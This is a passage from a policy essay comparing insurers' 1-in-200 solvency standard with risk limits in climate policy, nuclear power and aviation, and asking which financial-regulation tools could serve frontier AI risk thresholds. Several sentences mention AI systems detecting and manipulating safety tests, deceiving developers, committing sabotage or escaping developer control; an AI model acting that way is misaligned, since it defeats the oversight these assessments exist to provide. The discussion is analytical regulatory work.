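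The current programme expires at the end of 2027. The House of Representatives voted 373 to 15 in June 2026 to extend it (Roundtable Weekly, *House Passes Seven-Year TRIA Reauthorization*, 2026). The House bill would also raise the minimum loss for an event to count as an act of terrorism from $5 million to $10 million, starting in 2029. The Senate passed its own bill without opposition on 28 September (Hemenway, *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*, 2026). Both bills would extend the programme by seven years but differ on key thresholds (Rosanes, *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution*, 2026).

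British insurers and the government set up Pool Re in 1993, after bombings by the Irish Republican Army had led reinsurers to withdraw terrorism cover. If Pool Re runs out of money to pay claims, the Treasury lends it the rest, and Pool Re has to repay the loan out of later premiums. This guarantee has no formal limit, but its value depends on how much the British government can borrow and tax after an attack.

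**Nuclear accidents.** After an accident, the operators of the United States' approximately 95 reactors would together contribute just under $16 billion on top of the $500 million from the site's insurance. The Japanese government has put the cost of the 2011 Fukushima accident, including decommissioning, at more than ¥23 trillion (well over $100 billion). A comparable accident in the United States could therefore cost several times the cap.

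### Who pays above the caps

When a disaster leaves most of a country intact, taxpayers usually bear the losses, after a political decision. In 2021, more than a year into the Covid-19 pandemic, the British government and Lloyd's launched an £800 million scheme so that organisers of live events could get cancellation cover. Such improvised help can be generous, but nobody can plan on it, and the rules don't require firms to hold capital against the chance that it doesn't arrive.

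War has even less cover. Price-Anderson excludes claims from acts of war, Pool Re excludes war damage, and TRIA excludes acts that are part of a war declared by Congress, except for injuries to employees. Britain created a compulsory scheme for war damage to property in 1941, months after German bombers began destroying its cities. Property owners contributed and the state paid the rest, much of it after the war. The scheme worked because the British state survived and could still raise taxes.

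A government can spread a loss across everyone it taxes and, by borrowing, across future taxpayers too. It can also borrow abroad if other countries are better off. None of this helps if a disaster cripples every major economy at once, and the losses would then stay with the people who suffered them. Any backstop for AI disasters would have the same limit.

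## Whether a firm's failure standard can apply to humanity

Some actuaries and climate scientists argue that society tolerates less risk of ruin for insurers than for the planet. They point out that an EU insurer must keep its yearly chance of ruin to 0.5%, while governments accept much larger chances of a ruined climate. The comparison is a good way to make governments say how much risk they accept. But it often compares a yearly probability with a probability over a whole century. A 0.5% chance each year would also be a very lax standard for human survival.

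### Who makes the comparison

In a 2014 talk, *Risk Management and Climate Change*, the British actuary Bettis argued that climate policy should above all limit the probability of ruin to an "acceptably small value". *Climate Change*, a 2015 risk assessment by King, Schrag and colleagues, commissioned by the UK Foreign Office, cites Bettis for the argument that if a stable climate matters as much as an insurer's solvency, people should apply "no less a cut-off point" to climate risks. This is a claim about which risks deserve attention, not about how much risk is acceptable. King and colleagues add that the UK's risk register covers industrial accidents as unlikely as 1 in 20,000.

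According to *Planetary Solvency* (Trust, Saye and colleagues, 2025), common carbon budgets (the amounts of carbon dioxide the world can still emit) give at most a 50% chance of keeping warming to 1.5°C. The chance of failure is therefore at least 50%, which the report calls very high compared with "society's appetite for insurance company failure", which is 0.5%.

The 50% chance covers the rest of the century, while the 0.5% chance covers a single year. A yearly chance of 0.5% compounds to 31% over the 75 years to 2100, and a 50% chance over those 75 years is equivalent to about 0.9% a year. Over the same period, the two chances therefore differ by a factor of less than two, rather than 100. The outcomes also differ, because warming of 1.6°C would miss the target without ruining the world.

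*The risk of climate ruin* (Bettis, Dietz and Silver, 2016) avoids both problems by defining ruin as 4°C of warming and comparing risks over a century. Over that period, the legal limit on an insurer's risk of failure is about 40%. Large reinsurers usually aim for an AA credit rating, and companies with that rating default at about 0.02% a year, or 2% a century. The model results used in the paper give a 0% to 27% chance of eventually passing 4°C from past emissions alone, and an 18% to 69% chance if total emissions reach 2,000 billion tonnes of carbon, four times the past total.

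They conclude that the world is running a larger risk than insurers are "prepared or allowed" to run. Their figures support "prepared" much better than "allowed". Even 27% is far above the 2% that strong insurers choose, but it is below the 40% that the law would allow over a century.

### The Planetary Solvency method

The Institute and Faculty of Actuaries (IFoA), the UK's professional body for actuaries, and the University of Exeter have used the analogy to design a method for assessing global risks, and they include an illustrative assessment. They call the planet solvent as long as nature keeps supplying what societies depend on, such as food, water and a stable climate. Trust and colleagues, including Bettis, define five levels of severity for each of five dimensions. The table shows three of the dimensions, leaving out nature and society.

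| Severity | Loss of GDP | Deaths | Warming by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | 1% or more | over 80 million | below 1.5°C, with limited overshoot |
| Severe | 5% or more | over 400 million | limited to 1.5°C after overshoot |
| Decimation | 10% or more | over 800 million | limited to 2°C |
| Catastrophic | 25% or more | over 2 billion | 2°C or more |
| Extreme | 50% or more | over 4 billion | 3°C or more |

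The scale has six bands of likelihood, from "extremely unlikely" (below 1%) to "highly likely" (90% or more). Each risk's colour depends on its severity and likelihood, and amber or red means the risk is higher than society should accept. Trust and colleagues rate climate and nature amber today and red by 2050. Over the same period, their rating for society goes from yellow to amber and their rating for the economy from green to amber. They leave deaths unrated because too little research exists.

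The ratings are the authors' judgements, and at least one is hard to defend. They call extreme warming "possible to likely", which on their scales means a 40% to 90% chance of at least 3°C by 2050. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, put 3°C at the top of its range for mid-century, and only under its highest-emissions scenario.

The best-known estimate is a 50% loss of world GDP between 2070 and 2090. Trust and colleagues took it from an earlier report by the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries (IFoA) that used a form of reverse stress testing. Such a test can show how a loss might happen but not how likely it is, so descriptions of the figure vary. The IFoA's *Planetary Solvency* web page says the economy "could" lose half its GDP. Grist's *Global economy could face 50% loss in GDP between 2070 and 2090* calls this a "plausible worst-case",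 while the University of Exeter's *Risk-informed policies needed to avoid climate meltdown* says the team "predicted" it.

The size of a 50% loss also depends on whether it is measured against today's economy or the economy projected for the future. If the world economy would otherwise grow by 2% a year, it would be about three times its present size by 2080. Losing half of that would still leave it about 50% larger than today.

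Trust and colleagues defend high estimates by criticizing low ones. Published estimates of the losses from 3°C of warming by 2100 range from 2% to 44% of GDP, and many leave out migration, conflict and tipping points (thresholds beyond which, for example, an ice sheet melts irreversibly). The 2% estimate assumes that climate change would hardly affect 87% of the economy. Trust and colleagues would instead start from the highest estimate and lower it as evidence comes in. Their criticism is a strong reason not to rely on the 2% estimate, but it doesn't show that losses would reach 50%. Higher estimates can also be unreliable. For losses by 2050, Trust and colleagues drew on a paper in *Nature* that the journal retracted in December 2025 because of problems with its data and methods.

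The death figures caused more confusion. Newspapers and campaigners read across the bottom row of the table and reported that 3°C of warming could kill 4 billion people. Climate Code Red (2026) calculated that 2 billion deaths by the time warming reaches 2°C, around 2040, would mean 130 million a year, about twice the current number of deaths from all causes. For climatetippingpoints.info's *Fact-Check* (2026), the geographer David Armstrong McKay asked one of the report's authors, who agreed that the death figures were not based on any specific analysis.

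The IFoA now explains that readers should take each column of the table separately. Two entries in the same row can have the same severity rating even if one doesn't cause the other, just as a hospital might call both a very high fever and an organ failure "critical". The explanation is clear, but putting 3°C and 4 billion deaths in the same row was always likely to mislead readers.

The scales are too coarse for human extinction. The death of half of humanity and the death of everyone are both "extreme", and a 0.9% chance falls into the same band as a one-in-a-billion chance. The method is better suited to showing governments which risks are growing. The Institute and Faculty of Actuaries' *Parasol Lost* (2026) uses it that way and calls for a recovery plan, much like the one an insurer must submit when it falls below its SCR.

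### What 0.5% a year would mean for 8.2 billion people

If governments applied insurers' 1-in-200 annual limit to human extinction, and the risk stayed exactly at that limit, the chance of extinction within a century would be 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or 39%. Humanity's chance of surviving the next thousand years would be less than 1%.

With 8.2 billion people alive, a 0.5% annual chance that everyone dies means 41 million expected deaths a year, about two-thirds of the number who now die each year from all causes. The actual number of deaths from extinction would be zero every year until the year everyone died, but the average still helps in comparing extinction with other dangers.

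| Yearly chance of extinction | Chance within a century | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (limit for insurers) | 39% | 41 million |
| 0.02% (default rate of AA-rated companies) | 2% | 1.6 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 820,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.01% | 8,200 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.00001% | 8 |

The table counts only people alive today. Anyone who also cares about future generations would consider the loss larger.

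The risk of human extinction from natural causes is much lower than the insurers' limit. Humans have existed for about 200,000 years, and Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall calculated in 2019 that they would almost certainly not have lasted that long if natural causes had more than a 1 in 14,000 chance of wiping them out each year. The insurers' limit of 0.5% a year is 70 times as high.

### Why an insurer's failure is tolerable

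If five out of 1,000 insurers fail in a year, their customers can go to the other 995, and new companies can enter the market. For the market, a 0.5% annual failure rate is therefore turnover, but there is only one humanity, and nothing can replace it.

An insurer's customers can also recover most of their money if it fails, but an extinction would leave nobody to compensate. If the small insurer from the first section lost €15 million instead of €12 million, it would have €85 million left to meet obligations of €88 million. Its customers would get back about 97% of what it owed them, before any help from a guarantee scheme.

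When a firm fails, other firms and regulators learn from it. After HIH, one of Australia's largest insurers, collapsed in 2001, a royal commission investigated the causes and the country tightened its supervision. People can learn about extinction only from smaller disasters and near misses, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they set up a hotline after the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. But people can also take a near miss as proof that existing precautions work.

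Supervisors also usually have time to correct an insurer's course, because the insurer can raise capital or sell fewer policies within months. Bettis and colleagues stress that the climate is different, because warming depends on emissions accumulated over centuries. A yearly limit is less useful if this year's decisions set the risk for many years.

Finally, people have to give something up to reduce a risk, whether the risk is an insurer's failure or human extinction. Under a normal distribution, raising the standard for insurers from 99.5% to 99.9% would increase the small insurer's SCR from €8 million to €9.6 million. At a 6% cost of capital, customers would pay an extra €96,000 a year to reduce the risk of a failure that might cost them little. Reducing the risk of extinction could mean giving up a useful technology, and at some point a further reduction is no longer worth the sacrifice.

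But that point is far below 0.5%. If people valued preventing one death at $1 million, cutting the yearly risk from 0.5% to 0.4% would be worth $8.2 trillion a year, or about 7% of world output.

Bettis and colleagues suggest that society might tolerate more risk from the climate than from insurers because climate risk may cost more to reduce, and because no one manages the world as a board manages a company. They note, for example, that the leaders in the Cuban Missile Crisis were not acting for humanity as a whole. Higher costs could justify a higher limit on risk, but the lack of anyone in charge only explains why the risk is high.

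Someone who thinks a yearly risk above 0.5% is unacceptable for an insurer should therefore not accept it for humanity. But the insurers' standard doesn't show that a yearly risk of 0.5% is acceptable for humanity.

### Limits where lives are at stake

Nuclear power and aviation are closer comparisons, because their regulators try to prevent deaths. *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, by Behrens and Özcan, compiles limits from several industries, including the American and French nuclear figures below. The other safety limits come from the UK nuclear regulator's Safety Assessment Principles, US and EU guidance on aircraft certification, and US rules for commercial space launches.

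| Field | What the limit applies to | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| EU insurance | Insolvency of one insurer, per year | 1 in 200 |
| US nuclear power | Core damage in one reactor, per year | 1 in 10,000 |
| French nuclear power | Core damage in one reactor, per year | 1 in 100,000 |
| US nuclear power | Large radioactive release from one reactor, per year | 1 in 1 million |
| UK nuclear power | Accidents at one site that kill 100 people or more, per year | 1 in 100,000, with an aim of 1 in 10 million |
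| Airliners | One type of catastrophic system failure, per flight hour | 1 in 1 billion |
| US space launches | Expected deaths and serious injuries among the public, per launch | 0.0001 |

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission introduced its safety goals in 1986 as aims for judging its own rules and did not make them conditions of a licence, so Behrens and Özcan overstate the American nuclear figures when they describe them as requirements for operators. Trust and colleagues cite another nuclear figure, a 1-in-10,000 hazard, which describes how severe an earthquake or flood a plant must withstand, not the plant's chance of failing.

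Most of the five-million-fold difference between the aviation limit and the insurers' limit comes from their units. Aviation regulators began with a historical rate of about one serious accident per million flight hours. System failures caused about a tenth of these accidents, or one per 10 million hours. Regulators then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible system failures that could be catastrophic, which leaves a limit of 1 in 1 billion per flight hour for each. An airliner that flies 3,000 hours a year therefore has a yearly chance of about 1 in 3,300 of a catastrophic system failure, which is about one-seventeenth of the chance of failure that the insurers' limit allows.

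These limits cover accidents that kill hundreds or perhaps thousands of people, and there is no agreed way to extend them to billions. One option is to hold the expected number of deaths per year constant. The UK limit of 1 in 100,000 a year for an accident that kills 100 people allows 0.001 expected deaths a year. For 8.2 billion deaths, the equivalent limit would be 1 in 8.2 trillion a year. Nobody could show that an activity meets such a limit, and the risk from asteroids probably exceeds it already. The calculation suggests that a limit for extinction should be much stricter than those in the table, but it does not produce a usable number.

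### When nobody can estimate the probability

A more basic objection is that a fixed limit doesn't suit a risk whose probability nobody can estimate reliably. Suppose one expert puts the yearly chance that a new technology causes extinction at 1 in 50, and another puts it at 1 in 10 million. A limit of 1 in 1 million would forbid the technology under the first estimate and allow it under the second. The decision then depends on the choice of expert, although the limit makes it look objective.

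Supporters of the insurance comparison accept part of this. Bettis and colleagues warn that their climate probabilities come from models and may differ from the real ones by an unknowable amount. King and colleagues say that assessors who cannot quantify a probability usually consider a "plausible worst case", which again takes judgement. But they also argue that a best estimate is usually better than none, since governments have to decide either way.

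Even in nuclear power, where engineers have plenty of data, real accident rates can exceed the limits. The world's power reactors have operated for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, and five have suffered severe core damage, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is about one for every 4,000 reactor-years, two and a half times the rate set by the American goal, although not all of these reactors had to meet it.

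The UK nuclear regulator relies less on fixed numbers. Operators must make risks "as low as reasonably practicable", which means adding safety measures until the next one would cost far more than it is worth. They don't have to prove that the total risk is below a limit. But the value of a measure depends on the size of the risk. Halving a 1-in-50 chance of extinction is worth 200,000 times as much as halving a 1-in-10-million chance. British safety regulators combine the principle with an upper limit. The Health and Safety Executive's guidance treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 as generally intolerable for a member of the public, and the insurers' 0.5% is 50 times that limit.

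Aviation regulators require catastrophic failures to happen less than once in a billion flight hours. No one can test this, since one aircraft would have to fly for 114,000 years, so engineers calculate the rate from the failure rates of components. Regulators also require that no single failure be catastrophic, however unlikely it seems. This second rule doesn't depend on a probability, so it still offers some protection if the calculation is wrong.

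Behrens and Özcan find that in established high-risk industries, governments commonly decide how much risk is acceptable and companies must show that their products are safe enough. The regulator can refuse permission to a company that cannot estimate the risk. If applied to extinction risk, this approach could block any new technology for which someone can imagine a path to disaster, so regulators would have to judge which paths are credible enough to require proof. For dangers such as nuclear war, no company applies for permission, so regulators have nobody to ask for proof.

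## What AI risk thresholds can take from financial regulation

To apply the insurers' standard to AI, a regulator would have to choose a harm, a period and a maximum probability. By late 2026, AI companies and lawmakers had described the harms in some detail, but the main texts set no maximum probability. Several parts of financial regulation work without one, and those could be the easiest to apply to AI.

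### How AI limits work in late 2026

AI developers mostly use capability thresholds, levels of AI ability that call for extra safeguards. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, published the first framework of this kind in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund), 11 other companies had adopted similar frameworks by early 2026. The table summarises the thresholds in the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July.

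| Threshold | What the AI system could do |
|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use them |
| New chemical or biological weapons | Replace the scarce experts a well-funded team would need, for a weapon at least as harmful as Covid-19 |
| Sabotage | Plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely |
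| Automated research | Replace all of the company's researchers at a competitive cost, or double the pace of AI progress |

Above each threshold, Anthropic recommends that every developer make a "strong argument" for safety, for example that attackers will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. It does not promise to follow all of these recommendations if its competitors don't. Neither the thresholds nor the recommendations contain a probability. The headings of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also state conclusions in words such as "very unlikely" and "low". One reader might take "very unlikely" to mean 5% and another 0.005%.

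Capability is also only one part of risk. A model that anyone can download is more dangerous than one with the same biological capabilities that only vetted laboratories can use.

California's *SB 53* (2025) defines the harm more precisely, as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The harm must result from the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. Developers of the largest models must publish how they set thresholds and apply safeguards if their yearly revenue is above $500 million. They choose the thresholds themselves, and the law does not specify how likely the harm must be for a risk to count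 as "material".

Developers can follow a voluntary EU code to comply with the AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of that code requires them to estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, but they can use a word such as "moderate" instead of a number. They must also define risk tiers based on capabilities, add a safety margin and release a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. The commitments on assessing and accepting risks set no maximum probability.

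CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that developers decide how much risk is acceptable but have to do so in advance, so they cannot adjust their tolerance just before a release. This protection is limited because a developer can update its framework, as long as it records the reasons and gives the EU's AI Office the new version within five business days. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. Revisions can be sensible when a technology changes this fast, but insurers cannot change how their own SCR is defined.

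*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) finds that developers often leave out safety margins and rarely explain how they combine separate risks into a decision about the whole model. If a developer accepts any risk below 0.2% and finds four separate risks of 0.15% each, all four pass, even though the chance of at least one disaster is about 0.6%.

Many developers also judge a model by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to some baseline, and they use different baselines. Ziosi and colleagues warn that the total risk can then rise unnoticed. If each new model is allowed to be 10% riskier than the riskiest one already on the market, the tenth could be 2.6 times as risky as the original baseline, even though every model met the limit.

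### Arguments about a numerical limit

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends that developers decide how much risk is acceptable and use that decision to set capability thresholds. In an example with invented figures, society accepts a yearly chance of at most 0.01% that a model enables a biological attack that would otherwise have failed. Twenty groups a year attempt a biological attack, each with a 10-in-a-million chance of success.

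The limit allows each group's chance to rise only to 15 in a million, and a model that raises it that far has reached the capability threshold. A model that raised it to 100 in a million would add 0.18 percentage points to the yearly risk, 18 times the limit. Its safeguards would need to remove about 94% of the added risk, or 99.4% if there were 200 groups instead of 20.

Nobody has good data on how many such groups exist or how often they would succeed. Koessler and colleagues therefore want risk thresholds to inform, but not determine, capability thresholds and release decisions. They would rely on risk thresholds more if estimates improved, and they think regulators have the most legitimacy to set them.

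A limit agreed in advance makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable. It also lets regulators compare different dangers in the same units, such as expected deaths. But Koessler and colleagues acknowledge that a limit gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. Bank supervisors have the same problem with banks' own models.

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) finds that risk management in nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines combines probability estimates with deterministic tests, which a system must pass however unlikely the tested event is. In finance, VaR and expected shortfall provide the probabilities, and supervisors' stress tests are the deterministic part. The paper, most of whose authors work at the nonprofit SaferAI, concludes that AI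 needs both as well.

They also sketch a system in which regulators require developers to model their risks, independent experts audit the models, and regulators compare the results with limits set in advance. They offer this as one option and leave the acceptable level of risk to democratic debate.

Touzet and colleagues' comparison with finance is weaker than their others. Supervisors choose severe but plausible scenarios for stress tests, not the worst-case assumptions the paper describes, so a bank that passes can still fail in a worse crisis. For the most severe AI harms, Touzet and colleagues want developers to prove that the probability is zero, which no stress test does.

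The US Navy's submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, is a closer precedent. It certifies a submarine only on evidence that inspectors can verify, such as hull tests, and rejects probability estimates because nobody can verify them. Touzet and colleagues concede that developers cannot yet provide such evidence for AI, because a model's behaviour comes from training rather than part-by-part design. If regulators demanded it today, they would in effect ban the models concerned.

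The OECD and the UK's AI Security Institute discussed the comparison with nuclear power and aviation at a meeting of experts during the 2025 AI Action Summit. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* reports that some participants considered similar limits hard to set for AI because the systems are new, keep changing and have many uses. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people first discussed limits for it.

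The reply is partly persuasive. The British engineer Reginald Farmer proposed a limit for reactor accidents in 1967, only 11 years after Britain's first nuclear power station opened. But reactor engineers could test pumps and valves separately and use their failure rates to estimate how often a serious accident would happen. AI models have no comparable parts, and that is a bigger obstacle to such estimates than the models' novelty.

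In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a "fixed, random probability of disaster". He argues that the risk depends on how people build and govern the technology. This is a good reason not to read a risk estimate as a forecast, but it is not a reason to reject limits on risk. An insurer's chance of ruin also depends on what its managers do, so regulators can require them to reduce it.

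### What each feature would need

The table compares five features of financial regulation with what AI regulators have to work with.

| Feature | What it needs | What exists for AI |
|---|---|---|
| A number fixed in law | A defined loss and a credible estimate of its probability | Definitions of harm, but no credible probabilities |
| A standard formula beside approved internal models | Data to calibrate the formula and staff who can check the models | Capability tests and developers' own assessments, but no common formula |
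| Escalating intervention | An early warning sign, legal powers and time to use them | Capability thresholds, with stronger powers in the EU than in California |
| Common scenarios | A supervisor to write them and results that it can compare | Scenarios that each developer writes for itself |
| Reverse stress tests | A defined catastrophe and people who can trace its possible causes | Definitions of harm and early methods for tracing causes |

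### A number fixed in law

The insurers' 0.5% is useful even though nobody can verify it, because a formula turns it into an amount of money. Supervisors can check whether an insurer with an SCR of €8 million has that much capital. Regulators would have to turn a limit on AI risk into safeguards, and it is uncertain how much any safeguard reduces the chance of a catastrophe.

It would take a long time to learn from experience whether developers were meeting the limit. Suppose a law allowed each developer a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of causing a catastrophe as SB 53 defines it. Even if ten developers went ten years without a catastrophe, the true yearly chance for each could still be as high as 3% (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval), or 300 times the legal limit.

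The harms also vary too much in size for a single probability limit. California's definition of catastrophic risk starts just above 50 deaths or serious injuries, while Anthropic uses the term for existential threats and the destabilization of global systems. A yearly limit of 0.5% might be debatable for harm at California's threshold but would be far too lax for human extinction.

Some safety regulators solve this with a curve that allows larger disasters only at lower probabilities. An AI law could, for example, allow a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of an accident that kills 50 people but only a 1-in-1-million chance of one that kills 50,000. Both limits equal 0.05 expected deaths a year. A legislature could make the curve steeper if it considered large disasters disproportionately bad.

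Given today's estimates, such a curve would work better as a goal, like the American nuclear safety goals, than as a condition for releasing a model. To set a public goal, a legislature would at least have to state how much risk it accepts.

### A formula beside companies' own models

AI regulation already uses a crude formula based on training compute. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and SB 53 applies above 10²⁶. Like the fixed percentages of premiums under Solvency I, these thresholds are easy to check but only loosely related to risk. Koessler and colleagues would use them only to select models for closer scrutiny.

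A better formula would follow the steps that lead to harm. Touzet and colleagues cite this one from earlier research:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(someone misuses it) × P(harm follows),

where each probability assumes that the previous step has happened. Capability tests help mainly with the first term. For the others, researchers have to ask experts. In one study, they showed cybersecurity experts increasingly difficult tasks that a language model could solve, then asked how likely attackers with that model would be to succeed at a particular step of an attack. If the estimates for the last two terms each vary by a factor of ten, the result can vary by a factor of 100.

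Insurance supervisors also relied on judgement to set the pandemic shock, but they could start from the 1918 influenza, whereas no AI disaster on that scale has happened.

A developer's own risk assessment resembles an insurer's internal model, except that no supervisor has approved it. Just as insurance supervisors can test internal models on a benchmark portfolio, an AI regulator could give all developers the same tests and compare the results. It could also copy the Basel floor, which limits how far banks can lower their capital requirements by using their own models. The AI version could be a set of minimum safeguards, such as protection against model theft, that every developer must have however low its own risk estimate.

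Someone independent would have to check the assessments. Ziosi and colleagues cite research finding that in early AI audits, the developer often chose and paid the assessor, decided what the audit covered and could sometimes block publication. A regulator could avoid much of this by assigning the auditors itself and collecting the fees from developers.

Anthropic warns that AI systems may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests, and that they might do much of the research behind a risk assessment. A regulator would therefore need evidence that does not depend on the model's cooperation. Supervisors of banks and insurers do not have this problem, because a portfolio of loans stays the same while an inspector examines it.

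### Intervention in steps

Capability thresholds can trigger successively stronger interventions, as in the ladder of intervention for insurers. This approach needs a warning sign but not an exact probability.

The weak point of these thresholds is that developers themselves decide whether they have reached one. Anthropic's earlier policy implied that the company would pause development if it could not add the required safeguards in time. Anthropic dropped this commitment in February 2026. Williams and Freund report that one reason was that a company facing a costly pause has an incentive not to declare that it has reached the threshold. Insurers have a similar incentive to hide losses, but accounting rules, auditors and supervisors limit what they can hide.

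The threshold for automated research still leaves much room for judgement. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a filing of 10 November in which Anthropic told investors that it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. In an assessment dated one day earlier, Anthropic had concluded that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. Both can be true, since the assessment concerns a single model and the filing concerns the company's progress, but a supervisor would need a rule for which of them counts.

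According to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Anthropic announced on 30 November that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. A supervisor might order a similar pause at the top of a ladder of intervention, but Anthropic started this one by its own choice and can decide when it ends.

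Regulators' legal powers over AI developers differ widely. California's SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. Developers can face civil penalties, but the law gives the state no power to stop a release. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission needs experts to use that power well, and the specialists who led the drafting of its safety chapter called for 100 staff in the AI Office's safety unit.

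Regulators also have less time to intervene with AI models than with insurers. An insurer's remaining capital protects customers while it recovers, but a regulator cannot effectively recall a model once people have downloaded it. Regulators therefore have to start intervening before release, and the code helps by requiring developers to estimate when they will reach the next risk tier.

### Common scenarios and reverse tests

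The EU code lets AI developers write their own risk scenarios, much as banks did before 2008. A regulator could instead give them all the same scenario, such as a criminal group stealing a model and removing its safeguards. Without having to estimate how likely the theft is, the regulator could then compare how long each developer would take to notice it and what the thieves could do with the model by then.

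A stress test for AI would require a pass mark. Unlike a bank's stress test, which ends in a single capital ratio, an AI test would produce several results in different units, and the regulator would have to judge which are good enough. Developers could also train their models to do well in a scenario they knew in advance, so the regulator would have to keep some details secret.

Touzet and colleagues object that AI has too many uses for anyone to make a complete list of accidents to test. Bank supervisors have no complete list either, but one scenario can stand in for others because very different crises reduce the same capital. AI safeguards are more specialised. Good protection against theft, for example, does not stop a model from deceiving its developer, so an AI regulator would need more scenarios than a bank supervisor.

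A reverse test could start from a catastrophe and work back to what would have to go wrong. Engineers do this with fault trees, which are diagrams of the combinations of failures that could cause an accident. Suppose a biological attack requires a capable model, a willing attacker, and either a way around the safeguards on the developer's public service or a stolen copy of the model. The fault tree shows that an attacker who steals the model bypasses every safeguard on the public service. The developer then knows that it relies entirely on its security against theft to stop such an attacker, even if it cannot estimate how likely a theft is.

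Reverse tests tend to produce the mildest event that meets the target. If the target were 50 deaths, a developer might describe a cyberattack on a few hospitals and stop there. A regulator concerned about civilization-scale events would have to set separate targets, such as a million deaths or a permanent loss of human control over AI, and require a scenario for each.

### Whether insurance could replace regulation

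Some lawyers and economists hope insurers could do part of a regulator's work. An insurer that pays for accidents has a reason to inspect developers, charge the careless ones more and refuse to cover the worst.

But insurers must first be willing to sell the cover, and many have moved towards excluding AI. In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI liabilities from business policies, although AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusion. Since January 2026, insurers have been able to use standard clauses from the data company Verisk that exclude generative AI from general liability policies. Other insurers, including Munich Re, sell separate AI cover.

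One reason for caution is that many customers could suffer losses at once. If 10,000 companies use the same AI model and a flaw in it costs each of them $1 million, an insurer that covers them all owes $10 billion. Insuring more companies that use the model would not spread the risk, because the same flaw would affect them too.

Even if insurers were willing to offer cover, limited liability would leave developers with weak incentives to prevent the worst harms. Suppose a developer has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $50 trillion of damage, and a safety measure costing $1 billion a year would halve that chance. If the law required the developer to buy $10 billion of insurance, the measure would reduce the insurer's expected payout by just $5 million a year, so a lower premium would hardly persuade the owners to pay for it.

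Insurance can still make smaller accidents less likely, and some of the same precautions would help against larger ones. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil also proposes letting courts award punitive damages after smaller accidents that could easily have become catastrophes. Developers would then pay for some of the larger risk while they still had the money. But courts would have to estimate how close each accident came to being much worse, with no better data than regulators have.

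Catastrophe bonds would secure money for damage in advance. Investors pay, say, $500 million into a trust and receive interest plus a premium. If a specified disaster happens, they lose their money, which goes towards the damage. Daniel Reti and Weil have proposed such bonds for AI, with riskier developers paying higher premiums. The payout would not depend on the developer staying in business, and anyone could see from the bonds' price how investors rated the risk.

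Investors like existing catastrophe bonds partly because hurricanes have little effect on share prices. An AI disaster could make AI shares crash, so investors would want a higher premium for covering one. The trigger is also harder to define. Instruments measure a hurricane's strength within hours, but investigators might need months to establish whether an AI model contributed to an attack. In 2025, catastrophe bonds were worth somewhat more than $50 billion in total, which is small compared with a loss of several trillion dollars.

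**A backstop like the Price-Anderson Act**, which covers American nuclear reactors, would combine compulsory insurance with a shared fund. Cristian Trout has proposed a version for AI in which developers would be liable, up to a limit, for catastrophic accidents whether or not they were at fault. If the 12 companies with safety frameworks each pledged $2 billion, the fund would total $24 billion. Each company would have a reason to watch the others, because it would help pay for their accidents. But a disaster that destroyed confidence in AI might leave several of them unable to pay.

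A limit on liability would also shield developers from the cost of losses above that limit. The fund would cover 2.4% of a $1 trillion loss. Nuclear operators have similar protection, but a safety regulator can shut down their reactors. Without such a regulator for AI, the scheme could encourage developers to take more risk.

The government could charge developers a fee for bearing losses above the limit, as Trout has also suggested, but regulators lack the probability they would need to set the fee. For a 0.1% yearly chance of a $1 trillion loss, the fair fee would be $1 billion a year. If experts' estimates of the chance ranged from 0.001% to 1%, the fee could be anywhere from $10 million to $10 billion a year.

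**Pricing written scenarios** is a proposed way to get better estimates from insurers without relying on them to pay for a catastrophe. A regulator would describe several AI disasters in detail and ask underwriters, who set insurers' prices, what they would charge to cover each one. Unlike the US Treasury's yearly terrorism exercise, this would produce probabilities as well as costs.

Suppose an underwriter quotes $3 million a year for a policy that pays $100 million if a stolen AI model causes more than 50 deaths. If underwriters usually charge three times the expected loss for such unusual risks, the quote implies a yearly probability of 1%. If different underwriters quoted between $1 million and $20 million, the implied probabilities would range from about 0.3% to 7%. The regulator could infer from the width of that range how little the underwriters know about the risk.

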